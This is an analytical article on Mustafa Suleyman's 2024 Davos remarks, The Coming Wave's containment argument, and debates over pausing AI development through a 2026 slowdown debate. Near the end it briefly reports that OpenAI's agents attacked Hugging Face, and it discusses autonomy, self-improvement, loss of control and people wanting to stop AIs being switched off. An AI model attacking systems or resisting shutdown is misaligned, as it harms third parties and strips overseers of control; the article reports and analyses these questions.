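# Mustafa Suleyman at Davos 2024 on AI risk and the question of a pause

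## Suleyman in January 2024 and the argument of The Coming Wave

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence companies DeepMind and Inflection AI. He was chief executive of Inflection in January 2024, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos about what AI would soon be able to do, why its spread is hard to control and which capabilities need regulation. He and the writer Michael Bhaskar had made the case four months earlier in their book, *The Coming Wave*. *The Coming Wave* argues that powerful technologies spread almost by default, that the spread of AI could do enormous harm, and that societies therefore have to learn containment, which means keeping such technologies under human control by combining technical, commercial, legal and international measures.

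Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman led its applied work until 2019, when he moved to a policy role at Google. He left in 2022 to start Inflection with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot for conversation, advice and emotional support. It trained its own large language models for Pi, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In September 2023, when Inflection had about 40 employees, Suleyman told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were already training the company's models and that 22,000 would be running by December. He expected to have models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, within 18 months.

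### From cheap technology to the dilemma

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin by arguing from history that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. In *Containment for AI*, published a few days after Davos, Suleyman (2024) gives the example of the printing press, which grew from one in Europe in the 1440s to about 1,000 fifty years later. He treats nuclear weapons as a "very partial and uneasy exception", since thousands of warheads remain and more states want them. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a paraphrase of the book, mentions that the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China tried to refuse new technology outright but failed in the long run. The rule is slightly less secure than it sounds, because people tend to call a technology foundational only after it has spread.

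Inventors also lose control of how others use their work. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) writes that Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted it for music.

AI and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living things, make this old problem much worse because both make powerful capabilities cheaper. A bench-top machine that prints DNA costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. Suleyman describes a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic at which a professor warned that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. AI could similarly make planning, persuasion and hacking cheaper, giving a small group the reach of a large organisation. *The Coming Wave* names four features that make these technologies hard to hold back. They serve almost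 any purpose, improve very fast, let small actors do disproportionate damage, and increasingly act without human oversight. Meanwhile, states compete, companies stand to make fortunes and researchers publish openly, so the work goes on whatever any one of them decides.

Governments would normally step in here. Citizens accept the state's monopoly on force in return for order and public services, an exchange that *The Coming Wave* calls the "grand bargain". The state struggles to keep its side when the power to do harm is easy to obtain. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect new kinds of violence, widespread misinformation, job losses and catastrophic accidents to hit governments that are already weak. Openness therefore risks catastrophe, but a government determined to stop the technology from spreading might end up watching everyone all the time. Suleyman and Bhaskar also reject giving up the technology,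 because they think stagnant societies tend to collapse and the world needs what AI could do for medicine and clean energy.

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The first claim is a forecast from history and incentives, and the second is a judgement about how bad things will be if the forecast holds. The need for containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it, and the authors admit that nobody yet has a plan that would. In *AI’s Wave*, a review from summer 2024, Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible.

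### Ten steps, and the use of choke points

The last part of the book outlines a ten-step plan that starts with computer code and DNA and extends to international treaties and mass movements.

1. Governments and companies should pay for research on technical safety on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Auditors should check that safety measures work, partly by attacking the systems on purpose.
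3. States should use choke points in the supply of hardware to slow development down.
4. Critics of AI should help to build it, because practitioners have more influence over a technology than people who write op-eds about it.
5. Companies should tie the pursuit of profit to a public purpose.
6. Governments should build technology themselves, recruit people who understand it, and license the most powerful systems.
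7. States should negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaties, with common limits on what anyone may develop.
8. Developers should admit failures and share what they learn from them, as the airline industry does after a crash.
9. The public should organise and demand control over the technology.
10. Someone has to make the other nine fit together, since separate programmes would leave gaps.

Suleyman's own career gives reason for caution about the fifth. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Google later appointed an outside ethics board of nine members, but protests over one member ended it within a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then backed out of a plan to spin DeepMind out as a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. When 80,000 Hours asked what might realistically come next, Suleyman answered that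 he was "really stuck".

Of the measures in the book, choke points come closest to a way of slowing AI development. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and very few firms can design them, manufacture them or supply the machinery to make them. A government with influence over those firms can decide who gets the chips. The United States did this in 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions had gaps at first. Suleyman estimated in the same interview that the H800, a weaker chip that Chinese firms could still buy, slowed their training by 30% to 50%, and that they could compensate by buying more. He expected the ban on the next generation of chips to hurt them much more.

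He does not claim that such measures last. In a line Mitcham and Fuchs quote, the book says that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable"; the time is meant to let safety research, auditors and lawmakers catch up. survival8's *Ten Steps Towards Containment (Ch14)* (2026) gives about five years as the period in which choke points might work, not as the date of any halt. That page is a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence for the book's exact wording.

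A choke point slows only those it cuts off, without their consent, whereas a pause, meaning a deliberate, temporary halt to developing more capable models, would have to bind the leaders. Suleyman and Bhaskar judge moratoriums "unlikely" because they cannot see how anyone would persuade states or companies to give up something so valuable on their own. Suleyman was willing to see some slowing at home as well as in China. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he suggested that the thinking behind the export controls could also be used to limit who develops the most powerful AI domestically, and said he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation". But he wrote in his January 2024 article that the aim of containment is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". The book's glossary goes slightly further, counting the ability to close down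 a technology as part of containment. Suleyman and Bhaskar want societies to have that ability but do not ask anyone to use it yet.

### Artificial capable intelligence and the modern Turing test

Much of this depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to have the effects the book describes. Suleyman thought the usual milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), was too far off to be useful. The book's glossary defines AGI as the point at which an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Artificial capable intelligence (ACI) is an earlier stage, at which a system can achieve a wide range of complex tasks but is still far from fully general.

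Suleyman also wanted a new test for AI. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if human judges who converse with it by text cannot tell that it is a machine, and by 2023 chatbots could more or less do that. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that the old test "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand". In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposes testing what an AI can do. Someone gives the AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the documents.

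In July 2023 he thought this might be as little as two years away, and that there would probably have to be a pause before anyone used such a system. The book gives a different timetable. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the book's forecast that an AI would pass with a few minor human interventions "within the next year", and probably with none in three to five years.

The test is vaguer than a forecaster would want. Suleyman never says how many interventions count as minor, and a single tenfold return could owe much to luck. When 80,000 Hours asked about the two-year date, he said the human oversight was a "cheeky addition" that mattered a great deal.

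### Objections to the containment argument

Most reviewers found the diagnosis more convincing than the cure. Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, doubts both. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale who was writing for The Guardian, points out that AI research has stalled before, sometimes for years, and that another stall would give societies time to adapt. AI has advanced quickly since the review, which weakens that hope. Shapiro's stronger example is a researcher in China who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born with genes he had altered. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, scientists condemned him, and no similar reports followed. So law and custom can hold back a technology that is within reach. It is less clear that they could hold back AI, because editing embryos offered governments and companies nothing like the rewards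 that drive the AI race.

Shapiro then goes through the proposals. Suleyman wants AI companies to spend 20% of their research and development money on safety, but gives no reason why firms in a hurry to reach the market would do so. He wants an anti-proliferation treaty, but says little about who would enforce it. He would also ban AI from political advertising, which Shapiro thinks would violate the First Amendment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman suggested that the big providers could forbid electioneering in their terms of service. This would avoid the legal problem, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not companies, but it would make the ban voluntary.

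Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They object mainly to the Apollo comparison. Landing on the Moon was very hard, but everyone could agree on what success looked like. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between the Moon landing and raising people out of poverty, and liken an international AI safety programme to the second. They also doubt that the European Union or the United States could lead the rest of the world into common rules. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for a US military journal, fully accept the containment problem but object to the reliance on the nation-state, since no state alone can contain a technology that almost anyone could come to use. They want states to surrender some sovereignty. Suleyman does propose treaties, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis, though a treaty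 among fully sovereign states depends on their willingness to keep it.

Suleyman largely agrees with his critics about the general difficulty of restricting AI. Someone had compared his wish to restrict the open release of future models to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and he told 80,000 Hours that the comparison was "absolutely spot on". He argued that people needed to have the conversation anyway.

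### Warning about AI while building it

Shapiro also noticed that Suleyman, despite his alarm, supports no moratorium, and added drily that "he did just start a new AI company". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, raised the same charge on behalf of several listeners, asking whether Suleyman was speeding up the race he warned about. The book calls for ways of "buying time, slowing down", but Inflection was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world and might soon train a model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

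Suleyman did not think so. He said the main danger was the spread of power into many hands, and that the existence of large models was a much smaller one. He saw no danger in training a bigger chatbot, because he did not believe a model would escape control just by growing. He worried instead about autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites and retrains itself. Inflection was working on neither, and he promised to step back from them when the time came. He also argued that staying out would achieve nothing: "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed." Taking part had at least brought Inflection to the White House in July 2023, where it and six other companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

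The first part of this reply fits *The Coming Wave*, which presents spread as a far greater concern than size. The part about staying out is weaker because every leading developer can say the same, and if they all do, the race continues even though each regards its own share as harmless. The book also blames this kind of reasoning for making containment so hard.

Suleyman conceded more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He had no objection to those available in 2023 and thought it good that Meta's Llama 2 was public, but he wanted limits on much more powerful successors. Such limits would also protect well-funded companies like his own from competition by free models. He admitted to "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but said he still believed he was right and hoped others would make the argument too. Wiblin, who pointed out that he did not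 run an AI company, agreed with him. Suleyman did not admit to a similar conflict over choke points, although limiting the supply of chips favours companies that already have them, and Inflection was about to have 22,000.

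## What Suleyman said at Davos, and what the press reported

Suleyman made three public appearances at Davos in two days. On Wednesday 17 January 2024 he gave an interview to the American business channel CNBC and answered questions at a town hall called "How to Trust Technology". On Thursday he joined a panel called "Hard Power of AI". The World Economic Forum used speech-recognition software to transcribe the town hall and the panel, and some words in the transcripts are wrong.

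### The town hall

Ben Thompson, founder of the technology newsletter Stratechery, chaired the town hall. The other speaker was Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University. She described experiments from 2011 in which her team set off fire alarms, filled a building with smoke and had a robot lead people away from the marked exits. People followed the robot even after it had made mistakes in front of them. Howard concluded that people trust machines too much until one fails badly, and then overreact.

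Suleyman agreed that users should be more sceptical. A database returns what someone put into it, but a language model works with probabilities and can answer the same question differently each time. Many people call the results hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, but Suleyman preferred to think of the variety as creativity. Still, Inflection's chatbot Pi showed a permanent warning not to trust it, and after a 30-minute conversation it suggested that users get back to the real world.

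Suleyman said that each generation of models used ten times as much computation as the last, and that accuracy had risen steadily with size. He predicted that two more generations would "largely eliminate hallucinations", taking accuracy from 80% or 85% to between 99% and 99.9% within three years. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2024), a machine-made summary of the session, also gives the 99.9% figure and the three years. Suleyman called this an order of magnitude improvement, but the share of wrong answers would have to fall by a factor of at least 15 and perhaps 200. He also named no benchmark, which makes the forecast hard to check, because a model can get nearly all of one set of questions right and half of a harder set wrong.

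He also expected models to start acting for their users. In January 2024 a chatbot mostly answered one question at a time. After the same two generations, he said, a model would produce a sequence of correct outputs in text, images and code. That would let it write a project plan or an analyst's briefing, or use a series of software services from other companies.

This depends heavily on his accuracy forecast, because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about one time in five. At 99% a step, it will succeed about nine times in ten. So Suleyman's agents needed either roughly the accuracy he predicted or a good way to detect errors. He came close to the second idea when someone asked how to judge whether an AI is trustworthy, saying that even if hallucinations never went away, a model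 that could accurately estimate how likely it was to be wrong would deserve more trust. Inflection had made Pi cautious about conspiracy theories and breaking news for that reason.

An audience member asked why Silicon Valley was so obsessed with AGI when it could be working on climate change. Suleyman replied that the point of AGI was to capture how people learn and apply it to problems such as climate, food and health. He rejected the view of some transhumanists that AI is the next stage of evolution. He then predicted that within three to five years there would be AIs "really equivalent to digital people", which would be as clever as humans and talk as well. Many people would believe they were conscious, and some of the AIs would say they were suffering. People who sympathised with them would want to give them rights, or to stop anyone from switching them off.

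Suleyman wanted to rule this out in advance. He said that "society today is for humans only" and should stay that way. He compared this to keeping AI out of election campaigns, which he favoured even though an AI might give voters accurate information. He conceded the choice was in a sense arbitrary, but thought democracy, with all its flaws, should belong to people.

Suleyman argued that humanists would struggle to win if everyone treated the question of whether AIs can suffer as a philosophical debate. He did not say that they cannot suffer. His argument gives a reason to avoid the debate, but it doesn't show that the humanists are right. If some future system really could suffer, his rule would give the wrong answer however good the evidence was. He could have argued that a model trained on human writing can describe suffering convincingly without feeling anything, so its statements about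 itself prove little, but he did not make that argument at the town hall.

### Control, open source and risk

Someone asked online how people could trust technology if they did not trust policymakers. Suleyman answered that as models get larger "they get easier to control", and that developers now set a model's behaviour in words instead of code. Thompson asked whether companies should publish those instructions. Suleyman thought there was a good case for it, though developers also shape a model through feedback. He put more weight on testing, and said many governments were backing evaluations instead of formal legislation. An evaluation might check whether a model would coach someone to build a bomb. Thompson objected that anyone could look that up in a public library. Suleyman replied that what matters is whether the model makes it dramatically easier.

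The claim about control is plausible for a developer who wants to keep a chatbot within set rules, because a model that interprets instructions more accurately will follow them better. But such a model is also more useful to anyone who gets around those rules. Following instructions better also doesn't mean a model will be easy to control when it carries out a long series of actions, as Suleyman expected the next systems to do.

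A cyber insurer in the audience pointed out that criminals would ignore regulations. Suleyman responded by discussing open-weight models, which speakers at Davos called open source. He thought they were doing "absolutely no harm" at present and deserved encouragement. But he said that in five to ten years, when models were four generations ahead, releasing them openly would empower everybody, good or bad, while regulators could more easily oversee a few central providers. If each generation used ten times as much computation as the last, those models would be trained with 10,000 times as much as the models of January 2024. He did not say at what point between the two open release would become dangerous.

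Suleyman also said that developers could already match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a model that needed one-sixtieth of the computation. He welcomed this as good for start-ups and open source. But if the trend continued, small groups would eventually be able to train for themselves what the large companies had declined to release, which makes any limit on open release look less durable.

Near the end of the session he listed the features that make an AI system riskier and that regulators should therefore start thinking about.

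- Autonomy is the ability to take a whole series of actions without human oversight.
- Contact with the physical world adds risk. Thompson suggested this one, and Suleyman agreed.
- High stakes are present in settings such as healthcare and self-driving cars.
- Self-improvement means that a model changes its own parameters or its way of operating with no human involved. Suleyman described it as a version of autonomy.
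- Generality means that a system tries to be good at everything at once, which makes it more powerful.

Narrow systems, human involvement and low stakes reduce the risk. Suleyman said regulation would have to intervene "at some point in the next few years".

A regulator could use this list without first settling what intelligence is. But the list has no thresholds, and generality barely separates the leading chatbots, since all of them, including Pi, are general. Combinations of features probably matter more. A general model that only talks is much less worrying than one that can also spend money unsupervised, but Suleyman did not explain how to weigh one feature against another.

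### The panel with Nick Clegg

Suleyman shared the panel with Leo Varadkar, the prime minister of Ireland, Karoline Edtstadler, Austria's minister for the EU and the constitution, and Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was there as Meta's president of global affairs. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin chaired the panel and asked Suleyman whether AI companies were sincere in asking governments to regulate them. Suleyman said they were, "but I think we are all a bit confused".

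According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he then predicted a "plummeting cost of power". He used "power" to mean the ability to absorb information, produce more of it and act on it, which is how governments, companies and individuals get things done. He expected AI to eventually give everybody this ability. He called that "massively destabilizing", because people who disagree would all have more means of fighting each other.

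Kuleba said that artillery in the war usually needs up to ten rounds to hit a target, because the crew corrects its aim after each shot, but needs only one with a drone connected to an AI platform. Suleyman added that much of the software behind Ukraine's resistance was open source, including software for targeting and for classifying images. He called such tools "omni-use" because "dual use", the standard term for technology with both civilian and military applications, no longer covered the range of uses. He repeated his argument from *The Coming Wave* that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and said everyone should therefore plan for that over the next couple of decades. The Ukrainian case supports his claim about spread, but it hardly supports restricting open software, since that software was helping a country resist an invasion.

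Sorkin asked whether having AGI first would be like having a nuclear bomb. Suleyman thought AGI was too far away for useful speculation. Yet the day before, he had forecast that digital people as clever as humans would exist in three to five years. The two statements are consistent under his book's definition, which requires AGI to outperform the smartest humans, but an AI as clever as most people would be close enough to make the consequences of AGI worth discussing.

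Clegg thought that predictions about AGI had distorted the whole debate in 2023. Every data scientist defined the term differently, he said, yet people were arguing against open source because of dangers in a distant future that nobody could guess at. In his view, the models of the day were very sophisticated autocomplete systems, "more stupid than many people assume", that could not reason or plan and did not know what their own words meant. Keeping them closed, he argued, would leave the technology to a handful of rich companies on the American West Coast, and people in developing countries would lose the most. If AI ever developed autonomy and agency, that would be "a different paradigm", but he thought it was nowhere near doing so. Because nobody can regulate what they cannot detect, he urgently wanted a common standard for invisible watermarks in AI-generated images and video.

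Suleyman agreed that the definitions were a mess, but he drew a different conclusion. He said "intelligence" was a distraction, a hazy concept that researchers had used for 20 years to excite people and win funding. He thought regulators should ask what a system can do, often by comparison with a human, such as whether it can plan, schedule, buy or book. People can observe each of these actions and assess its risks and benefits. He offered this approach as a complement to the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by how risky they are.

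Clegg replied that it was always better to regulate risks than the technology itself. Suleyman answered, "You might need to regulate autonomy; you just said that, right?" He meant that governments would have to regulate capabilities as well as applications.

Neither man wanted to restrict the open models of January 2024, so they disagreed mainly about when to act. Clegg would leave open release alone until systems began to show autonomy. But a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it would have to detect the autonomy before release. Suleyman's approach allows for this only if someone can reliably measure autonomy and generality, and he did not say how. He also did not answer Clegg's point about concentration, although he had admitted in 2023 to a conflict of interest over limits on open models. When Sorkin raised Inflection's closed models, Suleyman said that the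 choice was "more commercial" and that his models were better than Meta's.

The transcript has an obvious mistake at this point. Suleyman says that autonomy is more dangerous than a narrow system with a human in the loop, and that generality is more dangerous than narrowness, but the next sentence calls a narrow and specific application "more dangerous". The argument only makes sense with "less", and at the town hall he had listed narrowness as something that lowers risk. Digital Watch's *Hard power of AI* (2024), another machine-made summary, mentions the danger of autonomy but contains no similar sentence. Either Suleyman misspoke or the software misheard him, so quoting the line as his opinion would misrepresent him.

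Sorkin also asked who is responsible when someone uses AI to influence an election. Varadkar thought it was mainly the person who misuses the technology. Suleyman partly agreed, since it is hard to stop people from doing bad things with a phone or a laptop. He made an exception for specific capabilities, such as helping someone with no technical training manufacture anthrax. He said developers could withhold those capabilities at the source, in both open and closed models. This is doubtful for open models, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further and may be able to undo the developer's work.

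Kuleba was more worried about persuasion. He said an assistant gives one answer, while a search engine links to several opinions, and a state could try to shape that answer by filling the internet with propaganda. Suleyman expected millions of AIs with different values, and told people to look at who pays for the one they use, because the main customer of a provider that sells advertising is the advertiser. Clegg, whose company makes its money from advertising, said advertising lets a farmer in Bangladesh use the same product as a banker on Wall Street.

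### The five-year business forecast

A professor in the audience asked the last question, which was how long it would be until an AI agent passed Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and what that would mean for regulation. Suleyman restated the test as whether an AI could act like an entrepreneur and make a profit from a new product. He expected these capabilities within five years, and "certainly before the end of the decade". He said they would also be widely available and very cheap, perhaps even in open source, and added, "I think that completely changes the economy."

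The full transcript is missing the opening words of the forecast, but the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos* includes them. There, Suleyman says he is "pretty sure" about the five years. So he was fairly confident that the forecast would come true by January 2029, and more confident that it would by the end of the decade.

The forecast was vaguer than the test in his book, because he left out the $1 million figure and didn't say how much human help to allow. But it was also much bolder, because he predicted that almost anyone would be able to buy the ability cheaply, whereas a single AI might pass the test once at great expense. The session had already run over time, and he never reached the half of the question about regulation.

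### "Fundamentally labor-replacing"

The best-known phrase of the week came from Suleyman's CNBC interview. CNBC (2024) published written excerpts from several of that morning's interviews, but only a video link for his. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Mustafa Suleyman warns that AI is a 'fundamentally labor-replacing' tool* (2024) quotes the key passage at some length. Speaking about the long term, "over many decades", Suleyman said that society would have to think hard about how to integrate AI tools because, "left completely to the market", they were "fundamentally labor-replacing". He said they would make people smarter and more productive for the next couple of decades, but that their effect on work after that was "an open question".

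The warning was therefore conditional and concerned a very long timescale. Suleyman also said businesses could use AI to make existing work much more efficient and to do things that software had never done before.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told the panel the next day. If cheap AI can invent, make and sell products by 2029, it is not obvious why it would go on merely helping workers until the 2040s. Slow adoption by companies might explain some of the gap. But Suleyman said that AI able to run a business would completely change the economy, which does not sound like a slow adjustment.

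### What reached the headlines

Daniel (2024) covered the CNBC interview for Fortune in *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a 'fundamentally labor replacing' tool*. The full headline adds "over the long term", which is fair. But the quotation in the article replaces "over many decades" with an ellipsis, and Daniel writes that AI's effects will hit the labour market "by storm in coming years". A reader could easily conclude that Suleyman expected mass replacement soon. Daniel later quotes him on the next couple of decades and reports his remark that AI might have reached "a kind of peak hype for this moment", which CNBC used in the web address of its video. Business Insider's headline on the interview omits the long-term qualifier, but its article keeps the reference to decades.

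Business Insider (2024) led a separate article on the panel with Suleyman's prediction that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, and quoted it accurately. It also suggested that passing such a test would show what some experts call AGI, although Suleyman had proposed the test for a stage before AGI, which he had just told the panel was far off. It reported that he wanted researchers to focus on what AI can do instead of on "intelligence", but left out why he raised this on the panel, which was that governments would need to regulate those capabilities.

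The main exception was Arab News' *Debates rage at World Economic Forum over need to regulate AI* (2024), which reported his views on dangerous uses and on advertising. But it attributed to Suleyman the idea of a fine line between regulating the technology and regulating its risks. Clegg had made that distinction, while Suleyman had insisted that regulation cover capabilities as well. The article did not mention autonomy or generality.

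These are only a few articles, and Daniel's came out the day before the panel, so it could not have covered the exchange with Clegg. Speakers at Davos did discuss regulation. Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, collected remarks on AI by ten leaders, not including Suleyman, for the Forum's website. Several of the remarks are about safety or rules. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for governments to work urgently with technology companies on managing the risks.

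## Whether and when Suleyman thought AI development might have to pause

Suleyman raised the possibility of a pause at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, eleven weeks before Davos. "I don't rule it out," he said, and he thought that "at some point over the next five years or so" people were "going to have to consider that question very seriously". *The son of a taxi driver and nurse* (Milmo, 2024), a Guardian profile that quotes these remarks, sums them up as a possible pause towards the end of the decade. Suleyman was more cautious than that summary. He expected a serious discussion by about late 2028 and did not say how it should end.

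Neither of the World Economic Forum's transcripts from Davos contains the remark. Fortune (2024) and Business Insider reported on his CNBC interview without mentioning a pause. He may have repeated the thought in another interview at Davos, but that is unconfirmed.

At the town hall, Suleyman said that "we certainly can't slow down on the deployment or integration side". That concerns the use of AI, not its development. Someone could consistently want hospitals and offices to adopt existing models quickly while wanting a pause in training stronger ones. In practice the two are hard to separate, because revenue from fast adoption funds the next round of training.

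### The question at Bletchley Park

In closed-door sessions on the first day of the summit, delegates were already discussing whether to pause work on the next generation of frontier models, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. Bloomberg relied on official summaries, which appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) with a note that they are not government policy. They are evidence that people raised the idea, but not that any country supported it. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for the prime minister, told reporters that it was about "next year's models". Suleyman expected the hard decision about a pause to come several years later.

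He also spoke to a small group of journalists there. City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit* reports that he was pleased people were discussing how quickly AI was improving and which capabilities to regulate "over the next five to 10 years". He wanted governments to begin with the largest companies, including his own, because they had the resources and were building the largest models. City AM does not report him saying that a pause should also begin with those companies, though they would be the obvious place to start.

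### Not now, perhaps later

Suleyman had talked about slowing down several times that autumn, with varying emphasis. In his September interview with Axios, he said he would rather act too early. But he was also confident that people would keep control of AI, because it runs on physical things such as chips and fibre-optic cables. He said even an open model on the internet would be in "quite a well-policed environment". Only 19% of the 213 experts Generation Lab surveyed for Axios were confident that humans would stay in control. Suleyman's confidence makes waiting seem less risky, because a society that acts too late can still recover if someone can always reach the hardware.

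That month he also told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence that developers had to slow down because of a possible "runaway intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. He thought this might change in about a decade. He was referring only to danger from the model itself, not from people misusing it.

On 12 October, Suleyman and Reid Hoffman both opposed a pause at an Axios event in New York, although Suleyman thought coordinated containment would be necessary within ten years. Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi* (2023) also reports his prediction that AI would be 100 times more powerful within several years. Three weeks after the event, at Bletchley Park, he declined to rule out a pause.

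Opposing a pause now is consistent with expecting to consider one later. Suleyman's preference for acting too early is harder to reconcile with his demand for evidence, since acting early means acting before the evidence is in. He could reply that he wanted early regulation, including limits on who may develop the most powerful AI, and that a halt is a much more drastic step. This is reasonable, but it means that his preference for acting early did not extend to a pause.

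He also never specified what would trigger a pause. At a Council on Foreign Relations event he said that autonomy would be "the key question of the next five years", and that he favoured tight restrictions on it. Autonomy and self-improvement were the capabilities that would worry him, but he did not say how much autonomy would be too much, who would measure it or who would order the halt. In July 2023 he had suggested a pause before anyone used an AI able to pass his modern Turing test. That came closer to a trigger because outsiders could at least observe an AI passing the test, although by then a company would already have built the system.

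Suleyman was more worried about misuse, but his stated reason for not slowing down also did not address a model that reliably taught novices to make a pathogen. Such a model would be a good reason to stop and think, even if it never improved itself.

### Whether to pause early

Others had wanted an immediate pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. The halt would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to most AI development (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the institute's president, was one of the letter's leading supporters. The signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control.

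The main argument for pausing early is that developers can only roughly predict what a model can do until they have trained it. If they wait for clear evidence of danger, the dangerous model will already exist, and someone may steal or release it. If AI spreads as Suleyman expects, a pause in 2028 would also need the consent of many more developers than a pause in 2023, and controlling the chip supply would be a less effective way to enforce it.

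Demis Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, refused to sign the letter. He later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas for a pause to work, the whole world, including China, would have to join and somebody would have to monitor it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that he saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved".

Hassabis also thought that a pause could make things worse. If everyone stopped developing AI for ten years but kept improving chips and building data centres, a gifted programmer in a garage might end up with as much computing power as a whole data centre had before the pause. Far more people could then join the race, which would make it more dangerous than before.

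The hardware argument is strong against a long pause that leaves chips alone, but weak against a six-month pause, during which hardware would improve only slightly. Hassabis dismissed six months as too short to help, but that objection doesn't cover the options in between, such as a two-year pause that also restricted new data centres. The enforcement argument is much harder to answer, and nobody in 2023 had a convincing plan for verifying that Chinese and American companies had both stopped. Even so, Hassabis saw some hope in the small number of leading developers. If he is right, that is a reason to seek an agreement before there are more.

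No pause followed. By September 2023 the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was calling the upcoming British summit the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described this as a subtle change from the original goal. Tegmark had also turned to safety standards by the time of the summit. He said there that people worried about losing control of AI would have to support those worried about its immediate harms and win them as allies.

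### At Microsoft

Two months after Davos, Suleyman joined Microsoft, one of the companies that any pause would have to include. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*, reported that Microsoft had put him in charge of its consumer AI business and was hiring most of Inflection's staff. Milmo observed that he would now be considering the question of a pause inside a company with a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought the move made sense for someone worried about safety, because an insider can influence the critical decisions. Suleyman had defended Inflection in much the same way. By 2026 he was leading the development of Microsoft's own models, so he had a direct say in whether at least one large company slowed down.

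His estimate of the timing had hardly changed by December 2025. He told Bloomberg (2025) that he saw no large-scale harm and no sign of models "improving themselves, or operating autonomously". He expected these capabilities to start emerging in the next five years, "maybe 10 years", which roughly matched the decade ending in 2033 that he had given 80,000 Hours. On this timing, the serious discussion he had expected by 2028 could still come before the capabilities did.

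On BBC radio the same month he was more alarmed, warning that AI could become "uncontrollable" in the next few years without proper regulation, The Independent reported. He wanted the industry to commit to what he called humanist superintelligence, which he described as "always aligned to human interest" (The National, 2025). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and aligned AI does what people want. His description covered the kind of AI he hoped to build, but not what Microsoft should do if it could build a superintelligence but could not align it.

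As head of Microsoft AI, Suleyman also warned that future systems might need "military-grade intervention" within a decade, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief warns future systems may need “military-grade intervention”*. That intervention would come after the AI had been built, whereas people who want a pause hope to make it unnecessary.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

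The argument returned with much more force in September 2026. *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026) describes days of upheaval after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Only nine months earlier, Suleyman had seen no sign of models operating autonomously, but OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

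On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he added that "progress will still seem fast". Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quotes him as saying that "we owe it to humanity to try".

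1. Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access to the company, like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limited the rate of unchecked progress.
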